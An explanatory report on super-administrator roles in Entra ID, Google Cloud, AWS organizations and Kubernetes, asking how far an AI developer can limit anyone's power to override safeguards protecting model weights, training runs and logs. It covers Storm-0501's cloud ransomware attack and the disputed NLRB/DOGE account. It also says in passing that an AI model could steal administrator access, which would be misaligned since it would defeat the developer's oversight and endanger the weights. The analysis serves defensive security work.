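# Super-administrator accounts over identity, cloud and cluster systems, and whether an AI developer can do without them

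## What a super-administrator account is

A super-administrator is an account or role that can grant any permission in a computer system, including to itself. Every organization that runs on cloud services has at least one, and usually a handful. It is called the root user in Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Global Administrator at Microsoft, the super admin at Google, and cluster-admin in Kubernetes, software that many companies use to spread work across large groups of machines. The people who hold these accounts mostly do routine work, such as setting up services or helping a colleague who has lost access. These accounts matter because an organization's safeguards, including its approval rules, access limits and logs, are largely settings in the same systems, so a super-administrator can change them. At a company that trains advanced AI models, those settings protect the models.

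### Accounts, permissions and tokens

Microsoft defines an identity as anything that can prove to a system who or what it is, such as a person with a password or a program with a secret key. An account is an identity with data attached. A company's accounts are in its tenant, a separate instance of the service that Microsoft creates automatically when the company first subscribes.

An account's permissions determine what it may do. Each permission allows an action on a kind of object, such as reading files in a given storage area. A large company has too many permissions to assign one by one, so administrators group them into roles and assign the roles to people. The system checks each request against written rules called policies. AWS customers can attach a policy to the account making a request or to the object requested, and AWS denies any request that no policy allows. AWS's *How permissions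 and policies provide access management* gives the example of a user whose only policy allows every action on a database table called Books. That user cannot act on any other table or use any other AWS service.

Before the system can apply a policy, it has to establish who is making the request. Most large organizations centralize that check in an identity provider, such as Microsoft Entra ID, Okta or Google Cloud Identity, which confirms each user's identity to other systems. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards agency, calls the statement that the identity provider sends an "assertion". Engineers more often talk of tokens, a wider term for any signed, time-limited statement of identity or permission that systems accept in place of a fresh sign-in. In NIST's description, the organization sets up the account in advance, the user proves their identity to the identity provider, and the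 identity provider then creates an assertion for the system the user wants to reach. That system relies on the identity provider instead of repeating the check, and it will accept a "bearer" token from whoever presents it.

Engineers also distinguish a service's control plane, through which people configure it, from its data plane, through which it does its work. The terms come from network routers, where one part sets the routes and another moves the traffic. In cloud storage, according to AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, creating a storage area is a control-plane operation and reading a file from it is a data-plane operation. AWS's *Appendix A*, a supplement to the same guide, lists creating a role, attaching a policy to it and updating a trusted identity provider as control-plane operations. A super-administrator has power over the control plane and can use it to grant access to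 the data at any time.

### The right to change permissions

Unlike an ordinary account, a super-administrator account can change permissions, including its own. Many ordinary accounts can still do serious damage, such as an engineer's account with the right to delete a customer database.

AWS sorts the actions in its services into five levels: list, read, tagging, write and permissions management. Opening a stored file counts as read, while changing who may open it counts as permissions management. AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries* advises customers to restrict policies that include permissions management, or to monitor them regularly. This is sensible because the holder of an account that can change permissions without limit can use it to gain any other access, so a list of the account's current permissions doesn't show everything it can reach.

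Microsoft's Entra ID and its cloud, Azure, have separate permissions, so a Global Administrator in Entra ID may start with no access to the company's Azure resources. Yet that administrator can assign themselves a role over every Azure subscription in the directory. A subscription is the unit under which a customer holds and pays for cloud resources. The role lets the administrator see all of those resources and give anyone access to them. Microsoft's *Elevate access to manage all Azure subscriptions and management groups* gives ordinary reasons for the feature, such as regaining a subscription after a user has lost access to it. The step is recorded in the directory activity log rather than the standard one, so an auditor has to know to look there.

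The AWS root user serves a similar purpose. If a company's only administrator removes their own permissions by mistake, the root user can restore them. AWS's *SEC01-BP02 Secure account root user and properties* states that in some cases security policies cannot constrain the root user. Somebody has to be able to repair a system whose rules have gone wrong, and it is hard to give them that ability without also letting them break the rules.

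To keep users from promoting themselves, Kubernetes does not let them create a role that contains permissions they lack, or assign such a role to anyone, unless an administrator has explicitly given them the right to do so. The first user of a new cluster needs a way around this rule, because they have to grant permissions they do not yet have. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* tells that user to sign in with a credential from a special group. The default settings give this group the cluster-admin role, which allows any action on any resource. Microsoft likewise makes whoever creates a tenant its Global Administrator, and an AWS account starts with only a root user. In all three systems, someone starts with full power and later sets limits on it or consents to them.

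Job titles are an unreliable way to count super-administrators. Microsoft advises customers to have fewer than five Global Administrators, but other roles can also appoint administrators. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID (Azure AD) Roles*, a trade-press guide, lists a separate Privileged Role Administrator who also manages role assignments, so Microsoft's introductory page on Entra ID overstates the case when it claims that only Global Administrators can appoint other administrators. Anyone who can reach full control through a chain of lesser permissions is effectively a super-administrator, and so is any machine that can do the same. Microsoft counts any system that manages or brokers access to privileged roles as part of the control plane, including automation scripts and the servers through which administrators connect. It warns that an attacker who takes over a less protected system with authority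 over one of these can use it to gain higher privileges.

### One request at an AI developer

A researcher at a company that trains AI models on machines rented from Microsoft might want to open a file of model weights, the sequences of numbers that training produces. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*, weights are worth stealing because training is expensive. A thief with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the company's permission or restrictions.

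OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a real example of this arrangement, in which research systems use Entra ID for identity, Azure for the cloud and Kubernetes for running jobs, with weights in cloud storage. Some of these details have probably changed. After a security incident in July 2026 involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI wrote that it was raising the security standards of the environments in which it trains and evaluates models, and SecurityWeek reports that it is restructuring its research infrastructure.

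When the researcher signs in, Entra ID checks her password and a second proof of identity, perhaps a physical key, and issues a token in her name. The super-administrator at this layer is the Global Administrator, who can appoint other administrators and, according to Microsoft's table of permissions, reset the password of a user in any role.

Her request then reaches the cloud organization, the group of Azure subscriptions that holds the company's storage and machines. According to Microsoft, all Azure subscriptions rely on the Entra tenant to authenticate people, so Azure takes her identity from the token and checks only whether her role covers the storage area. At OpenAI, several people must approve such a role, and the grant expires after a set period. A super-administrator of the cloud organization is anyone who can assign roles across all the subscriptions, and any Global Administrator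 can become one.

She opens the file inside a job on the company's cluster, because the weights are too large and too sensitive for a laptop. Kubernetes checks that she is allowed to start jobs in her team's portion of the cluster. Someone with the cluster-admin role has full control of every portion, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

These systems record who asked for what, and when. The log has its own super-administrator, who decides which events the company records, where it keeps the records and for how long. If the company stores its logs in the same cloud organization as everything else, that person may well be the one who already controls the organization.

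These checks are separate for the researcher, but they are almost a single check for a Global Administrator. Azure takes its identities from Entra ID, the Global Administrator can take control of role assignments in Azure, and the machines and storage underlying the cluster and the log belong to Azure subscriptions. A company can make the checks more independent, for instance by keeping its logs with a different provider, but it has to do so deliberately.

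The most obvious abuse is copying the weights. A super-administrator of the cloud organization could grant themselves the read role that the researcher had to request. OpenAI handles approvals through an internal service called AccessManager, but has not said who can change its policies or whether someone with full control of Azure could assign the role without going through it. OpenAI also blocks network traffic leaving the research environment except to listed destinations, which makes it harder to get a copy out, but whoever administers that list could change it.

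A cluster-admin could instead change what a training run does by altering the code it executes or the data it reads. The company would then have, and might release, a model that differed from the one its staff believed they had trained. OpenAI requires several people to approve infrastructure code before deployment, and an automated process enforces the expected configuration, usually several times a day. This process would probably undo a crude manual change to the infrastructure within hours, but it would be much less effective against somebody who controlled it, and it could not recover weights that had already been copied.

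The remaining two abuses make the first two harder to reverse or investigate. A Global Administrator can disable other users, including other Global Administrators, locking out colleagues who might have reversed the damage. Whoever runs the log could delete the relevant entries, if the storage allows deletion, or stop the recording beforehand. An investigator would then struggle to establish that anything had happened or to identify who did it.

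### Who might misuse the power

One threat is a dishonest administrator who holds the power legitimately but uses it for money, for a foreign government or out of a grudge. OpenAI lists unauthorized internal access among the risks that its approval rules reduce. Requiring a second person's approval helps because the administrator must then find an accomplice or deceive a colleague. A log that the administrator cannot alter also helps, because most dishonest employees want to avoid being caught.

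A super-administrator account can be stolen even if every administrator is honest. AWS warns that anyone with the root user's credentials has unrestricted access to all the resources in the account. The system has no sure way to tell a thief from the owner. Better sign-in checks are the natural defence against theft, but they don't stop a dishonest administrator, who can sign in legitimately. Requiring approval from several people still works against a thief, unless the thief has stolen several accounts. The thief may also be an AI model. OpenAI cites the growing cybersecurity skill of its own models as the reason for tightening its research environments, and expects that models will soon do most security work, including defence against other models.

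The hardest case is an honest administrator who acts on a superior's orders. Suppose a chief executive tells an administrator to copy a model to a private server, or to add something to a training run and keep quiet about it. The administrator uses their own account for what looks like assigned work, so it passes every sign-in check. The colleagues who must approve the action and the people who read the log may all report to the same executive. Multi-party approval still helps somewhat, because each approver might refuse or tell others, but how much it helps depends on how free they are to say no. OpenAI's 2024 description covers insiders and stolen accounts but does not mention this threat, which is central to research on how insiders might use AI to seize power.

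A company can rely on its management to set and enforce rules that protect against a thief, but to protect against an order from senior management, it needs a rule that management cannot waive. Every system described so far gives someone in the company the means to waive rules.

Can any design leave nobody with this power? If not, who must still be trusted once every available safeguard is in place? Vendors already let customers give up parts of this power, but removing all of it is difficult. AWS lets an organization delete the root credentials of its member accounts, where its teams work, and creates new member accounts without them. But the management account, which governs the others, can permit recovery of a deleted root password and has its own root user.

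## Global and super administrators in identity providers

The people who run an identity provider have some power over every system that relies on it, including systems in which they hold no role. The top role is called super admin in Okta and Google Cloud Identity, and Global Administrator in Microsoft Entra ID.

### What the top role can do

In all three products, the holder can reset other users' credentials, including those of other administrators, and change the sign-in rules. Microsoft's version of these rules, Conditional Access, lets a company require a second proof of identity, a company device or a particular location before a user reaches an application. Anyone who can edit these rules can exempt an account from them.

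The holder also decides which outside identity sources the company trusts and which applications may connect to its accounts and data. Control over trusted identity sources can be used to impersonate staff. Connected applications are easy to overlook. One approved to read every employee's files uses its own credentials and can keep reading them after the administrator who approved it has left.

Finally, the holder appoints and removes other administrators. According to Okta's *Organization administrators*, the lower role of organization administrator handles most user management and policy settings but cannot manage other administrators, applications, the methods by which users prove their identity, or the servers that authorize applications. Those tasks largely determine who can get in and who decides. According to Okta's *Standard administrator roles and permissions*, only super admins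 can give Okta's own support staff access, so a super admin can also let in people from outside their company.

Okta requires every customer to keep at least one individually assigned super admin, and nobody can revoke the last one's permissions, according to its *Super administrators*.

Google warns in *Security best practices for administrator accounts* that super admin accounts control access to all of an organization's business and employee data. Few people need that much power for their daily work. Patronum, a software vendor, relays Google's short list of tasks that only a super admin can do: creating administrator roles, managing other administrators, restoring deleted users and setting up Google as an identity provider for other services. A company can therefore have far fewer super admins without much inconvenience, but each remaining one still has the same power.

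### From Entra ID into Azure

Because Entra ID and Azure have separate permissions, a Global Administrator needs two steps to gain full control of the company's Azure resources.

The administrator first turns on a setting in the directory's properties. Azure then gives that administrator the User Access Administrator role at root scope, the level above every subscription and every management group (a folder of subscriptions). Permissions at this level apply to everything beneath it. The role lets its holder grant access to resources but not change or delete them. Changing or deleting resources takes a second step, in which the administrator assigns themselves or anybody else a role such as Owner in any or all of the subscriptions.

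Microsoft's instructions do not involve a second person at either step. A company can require approval before anyone activates the Global Administrator role, but once the role is active, the holder can gain access to Azure without anyone else's involvement.

The access can also outlast the role that made it possible. ADSecurity's *Entra & Azure Elevated Access Revisited*, by a security researcher who first described the problem in 2020, warns that removing someone from the Global Administrator role has no effect on elevated access they have already taken. Microsoft similarly warns customers who grant the role for limited periods that the Azure permission stays after the period ends, until someone removes it separately. Until then, an administrator approved for one hour could keep control of every subscription.

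In 2020, according to ADSecurity, a Global Administrator could take elevated access without anyone else knowing. Microsoft has since made this much easier to detect. The directory activity log used to be the only record, but Microsoft now also adds an entry to Entra's directory audit log whenever someone takes or gives up elevated access. Customers can export these entries to Sentinel, Microsoft's monitoring product, or to another system, and set an alert on them. In March 2025 Microsoft still labelled the audit-log entries a preview and offered no service guarantee for them. It was also introducing a banner in the Azure portal that shows how many users have elevated access.

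These changes help a company that is watching, but they do not stop the administrator. Someone has to set up the export beforehand. The administrator can also take the second step immediately after the first, so an alert may arrive too late to prevent the damage.

### From Google's directory into the cloud organization

Google makes a similar division. According to its planning guidance, a Cloud Identity account contains a company's users and groups, while a Google Cloud organization contains its projects and resources. But the customer needs a super admin account to configure the organization, and the super admin can then grant the Organization Administrator role, which covers the organization's daily management.

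Google's *Super administrator account best practices* advises customers to put their Organization Administrators in a private group and to leave super admins out of it. It also recommends a separate login for super admin work and a physical security key, kept somewhere safe, for the first super admin account. These measures protect well against theft and careless use but do little against a dishonest super admin, who can grant themselves the Organization Administrator role or join the group that already has it.

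Google also suggests an alert for any change to an allow policy, which lists who holds which role in the cloud organization. The alert would catch a super admin who took the role directly. It would probably miss one who joined the group, because the directory lists the group's members and the policy would not change. A company would therefore have to monitor the group's membership as well as the policy.

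Many companies have their staff sign in to Google through another identity provider, such as Okta or Entra ID. Google has super admins sign in directly to Cloud Identity instead, so that they can still make repairs when the link to the other provider fails. Strict sign-in rules in Okta therefore do not protect Google's most powerful accounts, which need their own rules. Suspending a departing administrator only in Okta is not enough either, and Google tells customers to apply the same suspension policy in both systems.

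### Storm-0501

Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes how a criminal group used a Global Administrator account to destroy a large company's data. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0501, and it had attacked US school districts in 2021 and the healthcare sector in 2023. The company, which Microsoft does not name, had subsidiaries with separate Entra tenants.

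The attackers had already taken control of part of the company's on-premises directory, which manages accounts on the office network. Dedicated servers copied accounts and password changes from this directory to Entra ID. The attackers first tried to sign in to the cloud as several privileged users, but sign-in rules and a required second proof of identity stopped them.

The attackers found an easier target in another of the company's tenants: a Global Administrator account that belonged to no particular person and had no second authentication factor registered. They reset its password in the on-premises directory, and the synchronization service copied the change to Entra ID. They could then sign in and register a second factor themselves. Another rule still required them to use a machine registered in both directories, so they moved through the company's network until they found one.

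Anyone who could reset that password in the on-premises directory could therefore become a Global Administrator in the cloud, whatever their job title. Microsoft now advises customers to create Global Administrator accounts only in the cloud, not linked to an on-premises directory, and to make sure every privileged user has already registered a second authentication factor.

The group used the role to add its own tenant as a trusted identity source, which let it sign in as almost any user. It elevated its access and made itself Owner of every subscription it could reach. It then searched for the company's valuable data and backups, copied data out of Azure storage and began deleting resources, including storage accounts, copies of machine disks and backups. It could delete the backups because the stolen account controlled them too.

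Some of the deletions failed at first because the company had placed locks on certain resources, which prevent deletion until someone removes the lock, and immutability policies on some of its storage, which prevent anyone from changing or deleting the data. The attackers removed several locks and policies and continued deleting, but other immutability policies stayed in place. The attackers tried to make the data protected by those policies unreadable by encrypting it with a new key and then deleting the key. Azure keeps deleted keys recoverable for 90 days by default, so the company could get the key back.

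Microsoft does not explain why some immutability policies survived. The attackers had the highest privileges in the tenant but could not, or at least did not, switch these policies off. A lock that an Owner can remove helps prevent accidents but does little against an attacker who has become Owner. Neither a lock nor an immutability policy prevents copying, and for an AI developer, theft of the model weights would probably be worse than their deletion.

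After the deletions, the group demanded a ransom over Microsoft Teams, using the account of one of the company's own users.

### The National Labor Relations Board

Storm-0501 stole its access, but in April 2025 a US government employee alleged that outsiders with official backing had demanded theirs. Daniel Berulis worked on cloud systems at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), an independent agency that handles disputes between employers, unions and workers. He said the outsiders came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created by executive order in January. The order told agency heads to ensure "full and prompt access" to their unclassified records and IT systems, according to *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO.

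Berulis made his allegations in a sworn declaration, which his lawyers sent to the Senate Intelligence Committee with Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025). His central claim is second-hand. He wrote that on March 3 an assistant chief information officer passed on instructions to give DOGE staff "tenant owner" accounts and keep no record of creating them. These accounts, he wrote, had almost unrestricted power to read, copy and alter data. The agency had roles designed for auditors, but according to Berulis the suggestion that DOGE use those instead was not open to discussion, and he and his colleagues were also told to hand over any account that DOGE requested.

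By contrast, Berulis said that regular staff like him could become Global Administrators for an hour at most, and only after giving a reason and getting approval. If his account is accurate, the agency had a sensible system of temporary access, but its managers waived it when someone with enough authority asked. The system could be bypassed without a thief or dishonest administrator because staff followed an instruction.

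Berulis's description of the accounts is harder to assess. "Tenant owner" is not a standard role in Entra ID, yet he ranked it well above Global Administrator. He may have meant an account with the Owner role over all of the agency's Azure subscriptions. But a Global Administrator can use elevated access to obtain that role, so the gap is smaller than he suggested. He also wrote that such an account could hide resources even from Global Administrators. This is difficult to reconcile with Microsoft's documentation, since a Global Administrator who takes elevated access can view every resource in the tenant.

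In the following days Berulis found that a section of records about new network resources was missing, a monitoring tool was off, and someone had changed long-standing sign-in rules without documentation. He saw about 10 gigabytes of data leave the agency's case management system, followed by a similar spike in traffic leaving its network. He also described more than 20 attempts to sign in from an address in Russia's Far East, apparently with correct passwords for newly created accounts that he linked to DOGE. The agency's ban on foreign sign-ins blocked them. His lawyers' covering letter goes further than his declaration, referring to "near real-time access by users in Russia".

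Berulis acknowledged that he did not know which accounts DOGE staff had used and that it was impossible to prove what data had left. The agency had generic administrative accounts whose use nobody routinely reviewed, and it lacked the tools to detect an insider. Missing logs would fit a deliberate effort to hide something, but with such weak monitoring they could also result from poor configuration. The altered sign-in rules are harder to explain that way, because someone with administrative rights must have changed them, though that person may not have come from DOGE.

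NPR's *A whistleblower's disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025) reports that internal documents corroborated the whistleblower's account and that 11 technical experts reviewed it. Such a review can show that his suspicions were reasonable, but it can't easily identify who was responsible.

The NLRB denied the allegations. NPR (2025) reported in May that the agency's spokesman, Tim Bearese, had said DOGE neither requested nor received access to the agency's systems, and that an internal investigation had found no breach. A White House spokeswoman told NPR (2025) that DOGE's team had been "extremely public and transparent", but her statement did not address the alleged accounts. Berulis said that in early April he and the agency's head of security were told to drop a planned report to the government's cyber incident response team.

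The NLRB's inspector general opened an investigation in May 2025. It was still under way in July 2026, according to a WIRED article excerpted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026).

GAO's findings, published in April 2026, cover only April 16 to July 25, 2025, after the events that Berulis described. GAO left out the earlier weeks to avoid overlapping with the inspector general's work. NLRB officials told GAO that DOGE first contacted them on April 15. GAO did not test this claim, which contradicts Berulis's account of a visit in early March.

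During the period GAO examined, two DOGE staff members on detail to the NLRB requested access to seven human resources systems. The NLRB granted access to two of the systems. On one of these, an employee would have been able to create accounts, assign roles and purge documents. But according to the NLRB, neither staff member picked up the laptop they needed, and GAO found no sign-ins in the logs.

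The NLRB deleted the two employees' accounts on the two systems in August 2025, before GAO asked to inspect them, so GAO could not check what powers the agency had granted. The agency had kept their main network accounts, through which they would have reached the other systems, and GAO based its finding on the sign-in logs for those accounts. WIRED took the deletion to mean that the records of what DOGE staff had accessed were gone, which goes further than GAO's own account. The deletion leaves real doubt about how much access the two employees had been granted, but much less about whether they used it. It does not settle what happened in March, and neither GAO nor the inspector general has publicly confirmed or refuted Berulis's central claims.

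GAO had more trouble examining DOGE's access to systems at six other agencies, which is the subject of GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published on September 29. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* reports that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems at four of the agencies, but that GAO could not determine how extensive the access was from the information those agencies supplied. The other two agencies did not answer GAO's questions about access. GAO insisted that it had a legal right to the information.

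## Root and management accounts of cloud organizations

In AWS, a person's power depends on their role, as it does in Entra ID and Google Cloud Identity, and also on which account they work in. An AWS account is a container with its own users, roles, storage and machines. A large company may have hundreds of these accounts, which it joins into an organization. The account that creates the organization is its management account, and the rest are member accounts.

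Administrators can use the management account to create, invite and remove member accounts and set the policies that limit them, according to AWS's *The management account, trusted access, and delegated administrators*. Anyone with full permissions in the management account is therefore a super-administrator of the whole organization. The organization cannot later switch to a different management account.

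### How AWS decides a request

Within a single account, AWS usually allows an action if a policy attached to the user or a policy attached to the resource allows it. An organization can add two more types of policy, which can restrict access but not grant it. A service control policy (SCP) limits what the users and roles of a member account may do. A resource control policy (RCP) limits what anyone may do to a member account's resources in 25 services, including those for storage and encryption keys.

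A request has to fit within every cap:

Effective permissions = what the SCPs allow ∩ what the RCPs allow ∩ what the account's own policies allow

The symbol ∩ means "only what appears in both". AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that a request fails if any applicable policy explicitly denies the action, whatever the other policies allow.

SCPs and RCPs apply to different sets of people. Suppose a member account shares a storage area with a contractor who has their own AWS account. The company's SCPs do not limit the contractor, whose account is outside the organization, but an RCP does, because it applies to the storage regardless of who requests access.

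A company can attach SCPs to a single account, a folder of accounts called an organizational unit, or the top of the organization. AWS calls the top the "root", which is unrelated to the root user. According to AWS's *SCP evaluation*, an action needs permission at every level from the top down to the account, and a denial at any level blocks it. By default, AWS attaches a policy at each level that allows everything, so a new organization has almost no limits until someone adds them.

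According to AWS (2025), the root user has full access by default, without a policy granting it. In a member account, SCPs and RCPs are therefore the main limits on the root user.

### A rule against switching off logging

A company might keep its model weights in a member account called Research. CloudTrail, AWS's logging service, records activity in the company's accounts, and an organization trail collects those records centrally. To prevent anyone from switching off the recording, the company writes a service control policy (SCP) that denies stopping or deleting a trail, and attaches the policy to the top of the organization. MindMesh Academy, a study guide, lists this as a common use of SCPs.

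An engineer in the Research account has a policy that allows her to take any action. When she tries to stop the logging, she fails because the service control policy (SCP) denies it, and the account's root user fails for the same reason.

A member of the security team also fails, even though he works in a delegated administrator account, which is a member account that the company has authorized to run certain AWS services for the whole organization. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* states that the limits still apply to such accounts.

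Service control policies (SCPs) don't restrict users or roles in the management account, including its root user. An administrator there can therefore stop the organization trail, the company's central record of activity in all its accounts, if their own permissions allow it.

The exemption does not cover everything a user of the management account does in member accounts. When a company creates a member account through the AWS Organizations console, AWS adds a role with full administrative permissions that authorized users of the management account can take on. An account that joins by invitation does not get this role automatically. An administrator who uses the role to enter Research is acting as a role of Research, so the SCP applies to them. An RCP on the storage that holds the weights would also restrict a user who tried to read them from the management account.

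In both cases, though, the administrator can go back to the management account and remove the policy first. Such policies can't restrict the administrator in any account, because the management account is exempt from them and the administrator can edit the ones that apply to the other accounts.

### Why the exemption exists

AWS probably exempts the management account from service control policies (SCPs) to prevent lockouts. AWS warns that if someone removes the default allow-all policy without replacing it, every action in the affected member accounts will fail. Nobody in those accounts could then repair the mistake, but an administrator in the management account could. Without the exemption, AWS staff might have to make the repair, and customers would have to trust them with that power.

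SCPs do not restrain the people who control them. An administrator of the management account can rewrite an SCP, detach it or move an account out of its scope. They can also switch off SCPs for the whole organization, which detaches all of them at once. Switching SCPs back on restores only the default policy, and someone has to reattach the others by hand. A company that keeps no separate record of where each policy was attached could take a long time to restore its limits.

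An SCP therefore protects an AI developer well against someone who has stolen a researcher's account or a dishonest engineer in a member account, but poorly against an order from senior management, because an executive can tell an administrator of the management account to lift the SCP.

Even inside member accounts, SCPs do not restrict service-linked roles, which AWS's own services use to act in a customer's account, so the customer has to trust AWS to use those roles properly. SCPs also do not restrict a few minor tasks, such as signing up for the Enterprise support plan as the root user.

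An attacker who gains control of a member account may also try to remove it from the organization. AWS's incident response team has seen attackers do this, according to AWS's *CIRT insights*. Once the account has left, the organization's SCPs no longer apply to it and the central trail stops recording its activity, even though the account may still contain the company's data.

A service control policy (SCP) can prevent member accounts from leaving the organization. AWS's *Best practices for the management account* states that organizations created through the web console after July 10, 2026 receive such a policy automatically, and that it also stops member accounts from closing themselves. Customers must add the policy themselves to older organizations and to those they create with AWS's programming tools. Even with this policy, the management account can remove a member account from the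 organization.

### Centralized root access

For years, every AWS member account came with its own root user and credentials. A company with hundreds or thousands of accounts had to store the passwords, protect each one with a second authentication factor and retrieve them for certain repairs. In November 2024 AWS introduced centralized root access, which lets a company delete the credentials and make some of the repairs from one place.

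Deleting a member account's root credentials removes the root user's password, access keys and signing certificates, and deactivates its second-factor devices. The root user then cannot sign in or recover the password unless an authorized administrator allows recovery again. Once the feature is on, new accounts in the organization start without root credentials. A company with 500 member accounts could go from 501 sets of root credentials to one, the management account's.

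For the repairs, an authorized administrator opens a root session, a temporary grant of root power over one member account for one task. The session lasts at most 15 minutes. AWS permits five tasks:

- checking the status of the account's root credentials;
- deleting those credentials;
- allowing password recovery again;
- removing a policy that locks everyone out of a storage area;
- removing a policy that locks everyone out of a message queue.

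The administrator opens a session with a request called AssumeRoot, which is allowed only from the management account or from a member account that the company has chosen as its delegate. According to AWS, the administrator needs explicit permission to make the request, and a root user cannot make it. The company can limit an administrator to some of the five tasks. SCPs still apply during the session, so a company that has banned all root activity must add an exception before sessions will work, as AWS's *How do I set up centralized root access in IAM* notes. CloudTrail records what the administrator does.

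This improves security because an attacker has far fewer passwords to steal and can use a stolen session only briefly and for one purpose. AWS stresses that the feature does not grant full root access.

But the third task can lead to full root access. Once an administrator allows password recovery, anyone who can read the root user's email can set a new password and sign in as root, limited only by the organization's policies. A member account without root credentials is therefore safe only as long as the people who control the feature leave it that way. Some rare tasks still require a member account's root user, so the company may have good reason to restore the credentials. AWS advises deleting them again afterwards.

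The storage task, which AWS presents as a way to correct mistakes, would also remove a lock that a company had deliberately placed on everyone, for instance to seal an archive of old model weights. The administrator could not use the session to read the weights, but once the lock was gone, anyone whose ordinary permissions covered the archive could read them.

AWS strongly recommends running centralized root access from a dedicated security account, and *Security OU*, part of its reference design, takes the same approach. Staff then have less need to enter the management account, but the company has to guard both accounts, because someone can open root sessions across all its member accounts from either one.

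AWS also suggests automating routine repairs with a program that opens a root session when someone approves a support ticket. Anyone who can approve those tickets or change the program therefore has some control over root access.

### What still needs the management account's root user

The management account's root user must continue to exist and have a known credential, according to AWS. Root sessions cannot replace it, because an administrator can open them only on member accounts. AWS's list of tasks that require a root user includes several that the company may one day need in the management account:

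- restoring lost permissions to the account's only administrator;
- changing the root user's own password or access keys;
- opening the billing pages to other users, and some billing and tax tasks;
- unlocking a storage area or message queue in the management account whose policy shuts everyone out;
- requiring a second authentication factor on a storage area in the management account;
- authorizing AWS's support staff to recover an encryption key that nobody can manage any longer.

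The last three arise only if the company keeps storage, queues or keys in the management account. A company that keeps none of these there needs the root user mainly for billing and restoring lost access, so it can lock the credentials away and treat any use of them as suspicious.

AWS's *Identity and access management* recommends that two people control each root user, one holding the password and the other the second-factor device, so that neither can sign in alone. Protecting only the root user still leaves most of the power unprotected, because an ordinary administrator of the management account can edit service control policies and remove member accounts without the root credentials.

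### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud and Azure have no equivalent of the management account. Google's organization policies limit how people may configure resources, for example by restricting where they can store data. These policies also apply to the Organization Administrator, but that administrator can grant themselves the role needed to edit the policies and then remove the limits.

An SCP limits which actions people may take, whereas most of Google's organization policies limit how they may set up a resource. Google's deny policies are closer to SCPs because they forbid chosen people or groups to use chosen permissions. But anyone who can assign roles for the whole organization can also give themselves the right to change deny policies.

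Azure's management groups all sit under a single root management group. A company can attach rules to a group through a service called Azure Policy, and the rules apply to every subscription beneath it. Without such rules, the groups don't restrict anyone. A rule can stop even an Owner of the root management group from, for example, creating storage that is open to the internet. But the Owner can delete the rule or add an exemption, and a Global Administrator can become an Owner by elevating their access.

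| Cloud | Central limits | Do they bind the top administrator? | Who can lift them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | SCPs and RCPs | Not inside the management account | An administrator of the management account, or of a member account with delegated control over policies |
| Google Cloud | Organization policies and deny policies | Yes, until someone changes them | An Organization Administrator, after taking the right role |
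| Azure | Azure Policy rules on management groups | Yes, until someone changes them | An Owner of the root management group, or a Global Administrator after elevating their access |

A rule is useful even when it applies to an administrator who can remove it. The administrator is less likely to break it by accident, and a monitoring team might notice the extra step of removing it. The rule does not stop a determined administrator in any of the three clouds. AWS's exemption matters most for data and services inside the management account, where no central rule applies.

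### What the usual precautions leave in place

For this reason, AWS advises customers to keep almost nothing in the management account. Moving model weights and logs into member accounts brings them under the organization's SCPs and RCPs, but it does not reduce the power of the people who can edit those policies.

AWS also recommends giving very few people access to the management account and checking every month or quarter who holds the root user's email address, password, second factor and phone number. As with Google's super admins, each person who still has access is as powerful as before. AWS adds that recovery of the root credentials should not depend on any one person, who might be unavailable, which is sensible but means that more people have to be trustworthy.

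Delegated administration takes routine work out of the management account. AWS's reference design lists 11 security services that a company can run from a member account, including threat detection and the service that manages staff sign-in. The delegated accounts remain subject to SCPs, so delegating is better than giving the same staff access to the management account. But a delegated account can still have great power over the service it runs, and the management account keeps its own powers. If a company also delegates the editing of SCPs, the delegated account might be able to remove its own limits.

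According to AWS's *IAM resources*, large companies also divide these controls among several teams, such as cloud platform, security and identity, which review one another's policies. Review is good at catching mistakes and makes it harder for one dishonest person to act unnoticed. It fails if someone can sign in to the management account and make a change without review, or if reviewers do not feel free to refuse a superior.

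A more radical option is to shift some control over the policies from the customer's administrators to AWS. In 2026 AWS was offering a limited number of customers a simplified service in which it manages the SCPs and RCPs, including one SCP that the customer cannot change. This would suit few AI developers, because AWS's *Compare sign-up options* advises against the service for anyone who needs fine-grained control over permissions or the full range of AWS services. The customer can also end the arrangement by activating what AWS calls advanced features, which irreversibly gives the customer complete control of the management account.

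## Administrators of Kubernetes clusters

Training a large AI model takes thousands of machines, and many developers use Kubernetes to divide the work among them. A user submits a job, and Kubernetes chooses machines with free capacity, starts the job's programs on them and replaces programs that fail. Each machine is called a node, and a pod is a small group of programs that Kubernetes places together. The nodes and the software that manages them make up a cluster, which has permissions and administrators separate from those of the cloud.

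OpenAI has used Kubernetes for most of its history. According to the Kubernetes project, the company began running it on AWS in 2016 and moved its clusters to Azure a year later. OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 2,500 nodes* (2018) reports that the company still managed cloud machines directly for its largest jobs. Its *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021) names GPT-3 among the models that its clusters supported. ZenML's *Scaling Multi-Node GPU Inference on Google Cloud with Kubernetes*, a vendor's summary of a 2026 talk, reports that OpenAI's fleet team manages Kubernetes clusters for running its products and training new models.

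Anthropic and Amazon use Amazon EKS, a managed service in which AWS runs the central parts of the cluster. AWS's *Amazon EKS enables ultra scale AI/ML workloads with support for 100K nodes* names Anthropic as a user for Claude and Amazon for its Nova models. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatically generated account of a conference talk, reports that Anthropic's head of infrastructure described training Claude on EKS.

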